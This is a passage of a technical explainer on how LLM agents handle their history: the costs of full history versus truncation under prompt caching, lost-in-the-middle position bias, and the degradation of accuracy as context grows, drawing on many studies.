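# Limited context versus full history in LLM agents: when forgetting causes errors and when long context does not help

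## How an agent's history fills the context, and what it costs

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it. An LLM agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It opens files, executes commands or searches the web, reads the results, and repeats this until the job is finished, sometimes after hundreds of steps. The model keeps nothing between steps, so another program has to resend any information it should have about its earlier work, and somebody has to decide how much to send. Sending everything costs money and can make the relevant part harder for the model to find. Deleting or summarising earlier steps keeps the text short but may remove something the agent later needs.

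### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the tools and controls what the model receives. It first assembles a prompt from fixed instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the machine (such as the current folder) and the user's request. The server splits this text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. One token is roughly three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. The model then generates either a final answer or a request for a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of requesting another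 tool.

The context is all the tokens that a model receives in one call. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can process in one call, including its output. Windows have become very large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, which is more than the whole of *War and Peace*, at about 753,000 tokens according to *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026).

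Write o for an observation (the user's request or a tool's output) and a for an action. At step t the model receives its instructions plus

hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and produces aₜ. This is the full history: every earlier message, action and tool output, word for word. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, explain why agents use it by default. It is sufficient by construction, since nobody has deliberately thrown anything away. Their complaint is that it is also completely unselective, so a directory listing from step 2 stays as long as the user's most important instruction.

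Codex resends all of this with every request. OpenAI's API lets a request refer to an earlier response instead, but Codex doesn't use this option, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to serve customers who don't allow OpenAI to store their data. Using it would reduce network traffic, but the model would still have to take the history into account at every call.

### Three ways a past fact can fail

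Suppose an agent reads in a configuration file at step 4 that the project's database listens on port 5433, and needs that number at step 80. The number may be absent from the context because the harness deleted the old output or a summary left it out. If the agent notices the gap, it can open the file again; otherwise it guesses. The number may also be present but unused, if the agent tries the usual port even though the correct one is still in the context, 150,000 tokens back. Or it may be present but misleading, if somebody changed the port at step 50 and the agent picks the old number from the two now in the context.

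*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies agent failures and separates "insufficient context" from a "context miss", in which the agent reports information as missing although its context contains it, or fails to use it when needed. Telling the two apart requires searching what the model received, because in both cases the agent appears not to know the information. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the term "stale binding" for an answer that gives a value that has since changed. They observed such failures even in frontier reasoning models.

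The remedies pull in opposite directions. Keeping more history protects against absence, and it gives the other two failures more room.

### Attention and the key-value cache

A model relates the tokens of its context to one another through attention. In each attention layer it computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of each token so far, turns the products into weights that add up to one, and averages the values with those weights. The weight on token i is

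exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The ways of failing have a rough counterpart here. A deleted fact has no key, so no weight can fall on it, and an unused fact gets too little. As for outdated facts, Guo and colleagues traced the error in two families of open models, Qwen and Pythia, to attention that favours the old value over the current one.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. Adding text at the end leaves them unchanged, so the server can compute them once and store them in memory, in the key-value cache. The model then processes only each new token instead of recomputing the entire context, but it must still compare the new token's query with every stored key, so a longer context takes more compute per token. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gives the compute per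 token as c + βP, where c is the fixed amount needed to pass the token through the model's weights and β is the amount added by each of the P tokens available to it in the context. For Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, the two parts are equal at 124,000 tokens, and beyond that attention accounts for most of the compute. In a hypothetical version with full attention in every layer, they would be equal at 30,000 tokens.

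The server can reuse the stored keys and values on the next call because the harness has only appended to the old prompt, so the new one begins with exactly the same tokens. Providers sell this as prompt caching and charge much less for a cached token than for a fresh one. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports significant savings for all four models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but caching the full context, including tool results that change, sometimes made responses slower.

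Reuse stops at the first token that differs. The server must recompute everything after that point, even unchanged text, because that text's keys and values in the deeper layers depend on the earlier tokens. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*. If a harness shortens turn 2 just before the fourth call, the customer pays full price again for turn 2 and every later turn.

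The Codex team therefore tries hard never to change earlier messages in the context. An early version of one feature listed the available tools in an inconsistent order, and that alone caused cache misses. Bolin explains that when the working folder changes midway, the harness appends a message with the new folder and leaves the old message unchanged. This avoids a cache miss, but it also leaves an outdated statement in the context, which can lead to a stale answer.

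### A run of 100 calls, priced

Take an agent that makes 100 calls, with 5,000 tokens of fixed instructions and 2,000 tokens of new history per step. With full history the first call has 5,000 tokens of input, the second 7,000 and the last 203,000. For n calls, F fixed tokens and s new tokens per step, the total is

nF + s·n(n − 1)/2,

which here is 0.5 million plus 9.9 million, or 10.4 million input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. An agent that went on for 200 calls would read 40.8 million tokens, nearly four times as many.

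If the harness instead truncates the history to a sliding window of the last ten steps, no context exceeds 25,000 tokens and the total falls to 2.39 million. If every token cost a flat $10 per million, the sliding window would cost $23.90, compared with $104 for full history.

Caching reverses the result: truncation sends less than a quarter as many tokens as full history but costs about 50% more. OpenAI charges $10 per million fresh tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $12.50 per million that the server writes to the cache, and $1 per million that it reads back. With full history, the server writes each token to the cache once and reads it back on later calls. The 203,000 tokens of writes cost $2.54 and the 10.2 million tokens of reads cost $10.20, for a total of about $12.70. With truncation, each deletion changes the text directly after the fixed instructions, so the server can reuse only those 5,000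 tokens. The other 1.89 million tokens cost $18.90 at the fresh price, and the instructions bring the total to a little over $19.40.

The exact cost of the window depends on how caching is handled. Caching the history during the first eleven calls, before the window begins to slide, would lower it to about $18.7. Writing every changed token to the cache, even though none would be reused, would raise it to about $23.2. The calculation also leaves out output tokens, which cost the same under both policies only if the agent takes the same steps.

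The gap is wider at newer prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, a fortyfold difference. With cache writes at 1.25 times the input price, Anthropic's usual rate for its shortest-lived cache, the full history costs about a quarter as much as the window.

| 100 calls | Full history | Last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
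| Total input tokens | 10.4 million | 2.39 million |
| Largest context | 203,000 | 25,000 |
| Input bill, no caching, $10 per million | $104.00 | $23.90 |
| Input bill, GPT-6 Astra prices | $12.73 | $19.46 |
| Input bill, Claude Fable 5.2 prices | $4.07 | $15.27 |

### When the short context is cheaper after all

In this example, keeping the full history is cheaper than using a window only if a cached token costs less than about 17% of a fresh one.

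Bolin writes that with cache hits, running the model scales linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. That holds for the tokens the server has to process afresh, 203,000 of them here. But cached tokens still occupy the context window and require attention for every output token, as *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) notes. The customer also pays a little for each cached token at every call, and these reads already make up four fifths of the full-history bill at call 100. Full history becomes the more expensive policy at the 146th call. This would happen at the 172nd if OpenAI didn't double GPT-6 Astra's input and cache rates for any prompt above 272,000 tokens.

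Caches also expire. Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes, or for an hour at a higher write price. If an agent waits longer than that for a test suite or a human reply, the customer pays to write the whole history to the cache again. At the end of the example run, that costs $2.54. About six such pauses, spread evenly over the 100 calls, would cancel full history's advantage.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, put the trade-off into one inequality. Removing B tokens saves their cached price on each of the R calls still to come. It also costs the discount, once, on the S tokens that follow the cut. If a cached token costs a fraction c of a fresh one, removal pays when

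R·c·B > (1 − c)·S.

At c = 0.1, cutting 1,000 tokens that are followed by 5,000 others saves 100 units per call but costs 4,500, so it takes 45 further calls to break even. In the 100-call example, each deletion removes 2,000 tokens that are followed by 18,000 cached ones, so it takes 81 further calls to break even. Only the first eight of the 89 deletions have more than 81 calls left. Under this rule, it is best to make one large cut early in the run, with little text after it. Without a discount, c is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so any removal saves money.

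The inequality assumes that the agent behaves the same after the cut, which it often doesn't, but the reversal does appear in actual runs. Yang and colleagues had open models fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problem reports, with a harness that replaced all but the latest ten tool outputs with a placeholder. For the two main models, this saved 19% and 25% when cached tokens cost as much as fresh ones, but made the runs 116% and 87% more expensive when cached tokens cost a tenth as much. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tried 21 ways of randomly deleting text once it was two turns old, on two agents. The estimated cost fell in 26 of the 42 comparisons at flat prices, but in none with caching. Both teams applied list-price ratios to token logs and assumed that the cache never expires, which probably makes keeping the full history look somewhat cheaper than it is. The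 example's 98% share of cached tokens is realistic, though, since Yang and colleagues cite a record of 8,058 sessions with Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in which 95.6% of input tokens were cache reads.

The same effect appears when measuring computation instead of price. Wisznia and colleagues replayed 132 recorded runs from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks. Keeping only the latest five blocks of the model's reasoning took about four times as much computation as keeping all of them, even though it made the prompts 1.6% shorter. On another set of recordings, with the small model Qwen3-8B, dropping the earlier reasoning took 1.74 times as much computation as keeping it when the server could reuse its stored states, and 0.34 times as much when it could not.

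### What the provider spends

Belcak and colleagues measured something close to the provider's expense, rather than the customer's bill. They ran three open models on eight or sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, loaded a long text into the cache, and sent requests that each used a portion of it, of random length up to a set limit. Each request generated 1,024 tokens. The team raised the number of simultaneous requests to find the highest output rate the chips could sustain, then converted it to a cost per token at $3.85 per chip-hour. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied the cost of generating a token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6, and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next.

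The history was already cached in these tests, so prompt caching does not remove this slowdown. The model has to read more stored keys and values for each new token. In ordinary service, each user's history also takes up memory that could have served another user. The test may understate this effect, because all its requests drew on one text and could share one cache.

The prices customers pay reflect little of this. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. OpenAI charges double the usual rate for input and one and a half times the usual rate for output when a prompt to its GPT-6 models exceeds 272,000 tokens. Belcak and colleagues' remark that retail prices take no account of input length is therefore too strong in general, but it is right for the range they measured, which falls below that threshold.

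Whether cost is measured by list prices or by the cost of serving can change which policy looks cheaper. Belcak and colleagues also ran GPT 5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Verified with compaction, in which the model replaced its older history with a summary whenever the context reached 12,000 tokens. Accuracy barely changed, and the bill at list prices rose from about $168 to $203. When they rescaled the prices to reflect the cost of serving short contexts, the compacted runs came to about $41. That estimate rests on a guess, because they took the average ratio from the three open models, roughly five to one, and applied it to a closed model whose architecture and hardware they could not inspect. But an operator who rents chips instead of buying tokens pays the serving cost directly, so occasional large cuts to the history are better value for that operator than list prices suggest.

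## Why information in the middle of a context is used less

Whether an agent uses a fact that is still in its context, such as the port number from step 4, can depend on where the fact is. Language models have tended to make better use of information near the beginning or end of the context than of information in the middle. Researchers call this the lost-in-the-middle effect, after the title of the paper that established it.

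### The original experiment

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google and that a paragraph of Wikipedia answers. For each one, the researchers gave the model 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, followed by the question. Exactly one passage contained the answer. A search program chose the others by picking the most relevant passages without the answer. The researchers moved the answer passage to different places in the list and compared the model's accuracy. They also tested the model with no passages, to see how much it could answer from its training, and with only the answer passage.

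| Position of the answer among 20 passages | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| No passages | 56.1% | 48.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Answer passage only | 88.3% | 76.1% | 81.9% | 83.4% |

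GPT-3.5-Turbo's score fell 22 points as the passage with the answer moved from first to tenth, then rose 9 points by the last position, forming a U-shaped curve. With the answer in the middle, the model did slightly worse than with no passages at all, so the nineteen related passages without the answer lowered its score more than the right passage raised it. The other three models beat their no-passage scores by at least 7 points at every position. The U was also shallow for Claude-1.3, and LongChat-13B hardly recovered at the end. Most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's loss had already happened by the fifth passage, so "the middle" covers most of the context.

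The contexts were short by today's standards, about 3,000 tokens for 20 passages. Versions of the same models with larger windows gave nearly identical curves. Search results usually come in order of relevance, which might lead a model to favor the top ones. To test this, the team shuffled the near misses and told the model that the order was random, but the curve was still U-shaped. It was also U-shaped when they replaced the near misses with random Wikipedia passages, although accuracy rose.

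A simpler task tested matching without requiring the model to understand any text. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. With 300 pairs (about 15,000 tokens), the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy when the requested pair was at the worst position in the list.

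### How the architecture favours the two ends

In nearly all current language models a causal mask keeps tokens from attending to later ones, which gives early tokens more routes of influence. Take three tokens and two attention layers, and suppose that every token spreads its attention evenly over what it can see. After one layer, token 1 is still itself, token 2 is half token 1, and token 3 is a third of each. The second layer averages these mixtures, so token 1's share of the final token is

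(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 61%.

Token 2 gets 28% and token 3 only 11%, although no token prefers any other.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a more general version of this result. It holds for any text, even when attention is uneven, as long as the model's weights stay bounded. The share of token j after t layers is at most K·(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ for some constants K and ε, so with enough layers the share of every token but the first approaches zero. The proof covers only networks made entirely of single-head attention layers. It implies a preference for the start with no recovery at the end, whereas Liu and colleagues did see a recovery at the end.

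In a real model, residual connections add each layer's output to the token's existing vector instead of replacing it, so the last token keeps much of its own content. If every layer in the example keeps half of the old vector and takes the other half from the average, the shares of the first, middle and last tokens become 32%, 24% and 44%, which is a shallow U shape. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add residual connections to the general analysis and find that influence no longer has to collapse onto the first token. At realistic depths, its distribution across positions is often U-shaped.

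Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the exact curve for a network that has had no training. Its weights are random, so its attention really is close to even, as in the example. At a fraction x of the way through the context, the influence on the last token through H layers of attention alone is

(ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

which grows without limit towards the start. Residual connections add a spike at the very last token. Chowdhury then took an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, gave it 2,048 tokens and measured how strongly a small change at each position altered the final output. The curve matched the formula closely. The highest point was about a hundred times the lowest, and in the trained version of the same model about a thousand times.

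This shows where the tendency starts, but Chowdhury points out that influence is not the same as accuracy, and an untrained network cannot answer questions. The theory also fits the end of the context less well. It predicts a spike at a single token, which in the question task comes after the question, well past the last passage. The spike spread over the last 10 to 15% of the tokens only in the trained model. The theory of untrained networks therefore explains the advantage of the first passage better than that of the last one.

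### Position encodings, attention sinks and training data

Models also need information about token order, which most get from rotary position encoding. This rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on the distance between their tokens. Wu and colleagues show that, within a layer, the slowly rotating parts of these vectors make attention decline with distance.

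Across many layers, this decline competes with the causal mask. The formula is easiest to read for a simpler encoding, which subtracts a fixed amount m from the attention score for each token of distance. Up to constant factors, the influence of a token x places back is then

C(t + x, x) · e⁻ᵐˣ

where t is the depth and C(t + x, x) counts the routes from that token to the current one. The number of routes rises with distance and the second factor falls. Their product peaks at x = t/(eᵐ − 1), or about 3,000 tokens back for t = 30 and m = 0.01. An article on O'Reilly Radar describes the middle as the place where the two forces cancel out, but this formula gives a hump at an intermediate distance, not a dip. Position encodings are not necessary for a dip either: Chowdhury removed the rotary encoding from the untrained network and the U stayed the same.

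Attention weights must add up to one, so an attention head has to put its weight somewhere even when nothing in the context is relevant. In trained models, much of that weight goes to the first token. This is called an attention sink, and it leaves less attention for the middle of the context. Wu and colleagues connect it to the causal mask, under which the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. Attention sinks do little to explain why models use facts in the first passage well, because the weight goes to a single token regardless of its meaning.

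Training data also affects which positions a model favours. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured the start and showed no U-shaped pattern. Adding layers strengthened this bias. When the match was always either first or last, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worse in the middle. Real training text may have a similar effect, but it is unclear where in training this happens. Liu and colleagues suspected instruction tuning, a later training stage in which the instruction usually comes first. But MPT-30B already had the U-shaped pattern before that stage, and the gap between its best and worst positions fell from nearly 10 points to about 4 afterwards.

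Two other results from Liu and colleagues suggest that the causal mask alone does not explain this pattern. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters was most accurate when the relevant information was near the end of the context, while the 13-billion version, which has the same basic design, was more accurate when it was near either end than in the middle. Flan-UL2, whose encoder lets tokens attend to later ones, varied in accuracy by only 1.9 points across positions within its training length of 2,048 tokens, but on longer inputs it was less accurate when the information was in the middle. The architecture probably creates an initial tendency, and training determines how strongly it affects the answers.

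### Attempts to fix it

Moving important text to the start or end of the context can help, but it requires knowing which passage contains the answer. Going by the table above, moving the answer from the tenth position to the first would gain GPT-3.5-Turbo 22 points, and moving it to the last would gain 9. Liu and colleagues suggest reranking search results so that the passages most likely to contain the answer come first, which would achieve part of this gain, depending on how good the ranking is.

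Under a causal mask, the tokens of a passage cannot attend to a question that comes after them, so the question cannot affect how the model processes the passage. Liu and colleagues therefore put the question both before and after the material, which adds little text. On the identifier task, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 45.6% at its worst position to 100%. It barely helped on the Wikipedia questions, where accuracy rose slightly when the answer came first and fell slightly elsewhere. An exact string is easy to search for, but a question in ordinary language perhaps gives the model much less to match against.

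Attention weights can also be corrected directly. Chowdhury describes a method by Hsieh and colleagues that estimates how much attention a passage receives merely because of its position and subtracts that amount. Chowdhury calls the improvement significant but gives no figure. The method needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model cannot use it.

The clearest evidence on training with shuffled positions comes from the small networks of Wu and colleagues. Shuffling prevented the U-shaped pattern, but a bias toward the start remained. Chowdhury treats it as an open question whether training aimed at the middle could fully overcome a large model's tendency to use that part of the context less.

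### How large the effect is now

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the 20-passage test on newer models, with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, a large open model, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the original test. Most of the newer models were still slightly more accurate when the relevant passage was near the start or end. But 2.1 points is only about ten questions, and chance alone would nearly always produce some gap between the best and worst of five positions.

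The test was also easier than the original because Li and colleagues filled the context with random passages instead of plausible alternatives. Even Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, varied by only 6.8 points in English. GPT-5.2's result shows that a current model can use a clearly relevant passage almost equally well anywhere in a short context, but it is weaker evidence of how well a model does when the context is full of plausible alternatives.

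Accuracy varied even less with position when the model reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 38% of them and to pick out the most relevant passage in 28%. They conclude that reasoning models have almost no position bias.

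That conclusion is too strong. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school maths problems placed either at the end or in the middle of a context filled with other text, with 50 problems per condition. When the other text consisted of similar problems with worked solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 2 points lower with the problem in the middle of 8,000 tokens than at the end. When the similar problems had no solutions, it scored 32 points lower, with reasoning switched on. The table shows results for the four newest models in this harder condition at 8,000 tokens.

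| Model | Problem at the end | In the middle | Twice in the middle | In the middle and at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 72% | 96% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 86% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 68% | 100% |

For the five older models, when the problem was in the middle of the context, 76% of the wrong answers were correct answers to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. So the models could do the arithmetic but often solved the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues accept that interference from question-like text may explain this more than position does. They also moved the task itself rather than a fact needed for the task. Because they did not test the start of the context, their results cannot show a full U-shaped curve.

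In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed options instead of writing text, on questions from BABILong. The answer to each question depends on a sentence hidden in 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text. All three models were least accurate when the sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy was 80.4%. Duan and colleagues sorted existing questions by position instead of moving the same sentence around, so the questions in the middle may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern appeared even though two of the models are recent and large and the contexts were not long.

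In longer contexts, the curve often looks more like a slope that rises toward the end. *HELMET* (2024) tested an earlier generation of models on up to 128,000 tokens and found that they generally favoured the most recent text and often did better with text in the middle than at the start. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also reports that large models usually do better at the recent end, though it describes a case of the reverse.

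GPT-5.2 is the newest closed general-purpose model with a published test of this kind. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 appear to have none. Frontier models now find planted facts almost perfectly across a million tokens, so a large U-shaped drop in accuracy is unlikely on simple lookups, but they could still show the kind of confusion that Zhang and colleagues found.

### An agent's middle is its own earlier work

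In an agent's context, the instructions and the user's request come first and the latest tool output comes last. At the end of the 100-call example, the fixed instructions take up 2.5% of the context and the latest ten steps take up 10%. The 88% in between is the agent's earlier work: files it read, tests it ran and conclusions it drew. If the U-shaped pattern applies, the agent should keep to the original request and respond well to the newest output, but make poorer use of its earlier findings.

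A fact's relative position in the context also changes as the run goes on. At call 5, the port number from step 4 is in the newest text. By call 10 it is halfway through the context, and by call 80 it is 7% of the way from the start but 151,000 tokens from the end. The U-shaped curve gives no clear prediction for such a fact, because the tests above do not settle whether relative position or absolute distance matters more. The prediction is clearer for a fact the agent learned at step 40, which is in the middle by either measure at call 80.

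O'Reilly Radar describes an agent that had listed a program's bugs in a file and then had to write a separate report on each one. It produced templates with blank fields, although the bug data was still in its context. The developer fixed this by telling the agent to reread the relevant entry just before writing each report and not to paraphrase from memory. This fits the U-shaped pattern, but it is an anecdote. The new instruction put the data at the end of the context and also told the agent more precisely what to do, and either change could have fixed the problem.

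None of the position tests above varied where a fact appeared in an agent's own history, which differs from a list of passages. In the question tests, the question at the end specifies what to look for. An agent that needs a port number at step 80 gets no such question and has to work out that it needs one. This could make the problem worse or change its shape. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tested rules at five positions in the file that gives a coding agent its standing instructions and found no sign of a U-shaped effect, though the study could have missed a small one. The paper tentatively suggests that the effect is strongest when a question has a single target in the text, and a standing rule has no such target.

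For an agent, prompt caching makes restating a fact at the end of the context much cheaper than moving it there. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, adding a 500-token copy to the end of the history costs less than a cent. Moving the output of step 4 to the end of a 203,000-token context would cost about $2.40, because the server would have to process about 190,000 tokens again. The copy may not fully restore accuracy in a long context. At 8,000 tokens, adding a copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models that Zhang and colleagues tested to within 4 points of their normal accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four older models they checked were still 10 and 12 points below their normal accuracy.

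## What still gets worse as the context grows

The port number from step 4 may also become harder to use because there is more text around it. At call 5 of the example run, the context contains about 13,000 other tokens, and at call 80 it contains 163,000. When accuracy falls as the context grows, even though the needed information is still in it, researchers call this long-context degradation or context rot. It is easy to confuse with the U-shaped position curve, because a longer context also has a longer middle. To separate the two, a test has to keep the fact in the same position while adding text, or average over many positions.

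### Dilution

Attention weights add up to one, so every added token takes a share from the others. Suppose that one token holds what the current step needs, that its score is higher by d than those of the other n − 1 tokens, and that the others all have the same score. Its weight is then

eᵈ / (eᵈ + n − 1).

With d = 10, the token gets about 22,000 times the weight of each other token. Its weight is 0.96 among 1,000 tokens, 0.69 among 10,000, 0.18 among 100,000 and 0.02 among a million. The weight falls because more tokens share it, even though the token is as relevant as before. To keep a weight of 0.69 at a million tokens, d would have to rise from 10 to 14.6.

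In practice, competing tokens have different scores, and those that score closest to the right token matter most. A token that scores only 2 below the right one takes as much weight as about 3,000 ordinary tokens, so ten such tokens take as much weight away from the right one as 30,000 tokens of unrelated text.

This arithmetic describes only one attention head, one of several attention calculations that each layer runs in parallel, so it can't predict the context length at which a model fails. A model has many heads in dozens of layers, so an early layer can mark a passage as relevant and a later head can then give it a higher score. A fact usually spans several tokens, whose weights add up. Even a weight of 0.02 could be enough if the values of the irrelevant tokens roughly cancelled out. Training can also increase d, and some models restrict attention to a selected part of the context.

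In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution inside a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They put a whole collection of documents into its context and trained it to answer a search query with the code number of the right document. The model processed each document separately and restarted its position count for each one, so no document gained an advantage from its place in the collection. The table shows results for web search queries from the MS MARCO dataset. The last two columns describe the layer in which the model starts to settle on a code number.

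| Documents in the context | Right document chosen | Share of the layer's attention output that comes from the right document | Queries for which at least one head ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 91% | 98% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 19% | 51% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 6% | 33% |
| 10,000 (about a million tokens) | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |

At 5,000 documents, at least one head still ranked the right document first for a third of the queries, but very little of that document's content reached the layer's output. The total output shrank by only about 36%, so the values from irrelevant documents had not cancelled out and had mostly replaced the right document's content.

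The right document's score also fell as the collection grew, so d was shrinking while n rose. The model had only trained on 256 documents at a time, and one with more long-context training would probably stay accurate in larger collections. Gollapudi and colleagues tried multiplying all attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, which widens the right document's lead in a longer context. At 10,000 documents, this raised accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%. Restricting the later layers to the 256 documents with the highest attention scores in an earlier layer raised it to 18.8%. Both results support dilution as the cause of the collapse to zero. Both accuracies are still far below 95.8%, partly because the larger collection was also a harder test.

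### Two studies from 2025

The usual test of long-context ability has been the needle test, in which a model must retrieve a fact hidden in long filler text. By 2025 the leading models had nearly perfect scores. Two studies from that year argued that these scores overstated how well models handle long contexts. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable, but its tests were careful. The team kept the question and the needle the same and varied only the amount of filler, using eight lengths and eleven needle positions. Position made no notable difference in this task. Length did, and how much depended on three other things:

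- **Similarity of question and needle.** The team wrote eight needles for each question, some close to its wording and some only related in meaning. In short contexts the better models coped with all of them. As the context grew, accuracy fell faster for the needles that were less similar to the question.
- **Distractors.** One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. The team added sentences that nearly answered it, such as one with a professor's advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with length.
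- **The order of the filler.** All 18 models did better, on average, when the sentences of the filler were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Chroma has no explanation for this.

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better with the short version. Reasoning before answering raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. In another test, models had to copy out a word repeated up to 10,000 times with one different word among the repetitions. All of them got worse as the list grew. Because the output was as long as the input, this test may show a weakness in writing long texts as much as in reading them. Chroma published most of its scores as charts, so the size of these declines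 is hard to state.

These results leave open whether the models failed to find the fact or found it and failed to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the second possibility. They took short problems that models usually solve, put the problem description at the start and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the description and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2 points lower than without the essays. On the simplest task, adding up three of 50 listed numbers, its accuracy fell 59 points from a baseline of 96% within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell 8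 points.

The researchers then made the filler less and less distracting. With blank space instead of essays, Llama still lost 48 points on the addition task. In one problem it failed, x₁ was 100, x₂ was equal to x₁, and x₃ was x₂ + 46. After 25,000 blanks, the model correctly worked out that x₂ was 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x₂ and couldn't solve for x₃.

In the strictest version, the model could attend only to the problem and the question, not to the filler. Llama's score still fell from 97% to 47% on the addition task and from 57.3% to 7.3% on programming problems. Mistral-7B, another small open model, lost between 8 and 34 points depending on the task.

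Dilution can't explain this last result, because no extra tokens took part in attention. The remaining difference was the distance between the problem and the question, which changes how position encoding rotates their vectors. Du and colleagues suspect that training left the models with a positional bias. They also tested prompts with the blank space first and the problem right next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral, although the distance was now constant. The blanks did take part in attention in this test, so each experiment removed one cause but left the other. Removing both would give these two models exactly the same calculation as the short prompt, because their position encoding depends only on relative distance. The title's "length alone" is therefore best read as distance and dilution together, without distracting content.

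Larger models lost much less even then. With 30,000 blanks, GPT-4o stayed at 100% on the addition task and fell from 87.8% to 80.8% on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 improved from 83.2% to 89.4% on the same maths problems. (The Claude results in the paper are identical for two different tasks, so at least one set looks like a misprint.)

Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant text, then answers in a second call that contains only that text and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the context, this raised Mistral's score on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on questions about collections of documents. The method works only if the model copies the right text, and by 2025 the stronger models had little left to gain from it on such tasks.

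### How far lookup has come

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is a harder relative of the needle test. The context is a long conversation in which the user makes many similar requests. Several of them (eight in the eight-needle version) are for the same thing, and the model has to return the reply to a particular one, such as the third. A search for matching words would find all of them, so the model has to tell them apart by their order.

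OpenAI reports these scores for its second version of the test, in each case the best result at any reasoning setting:

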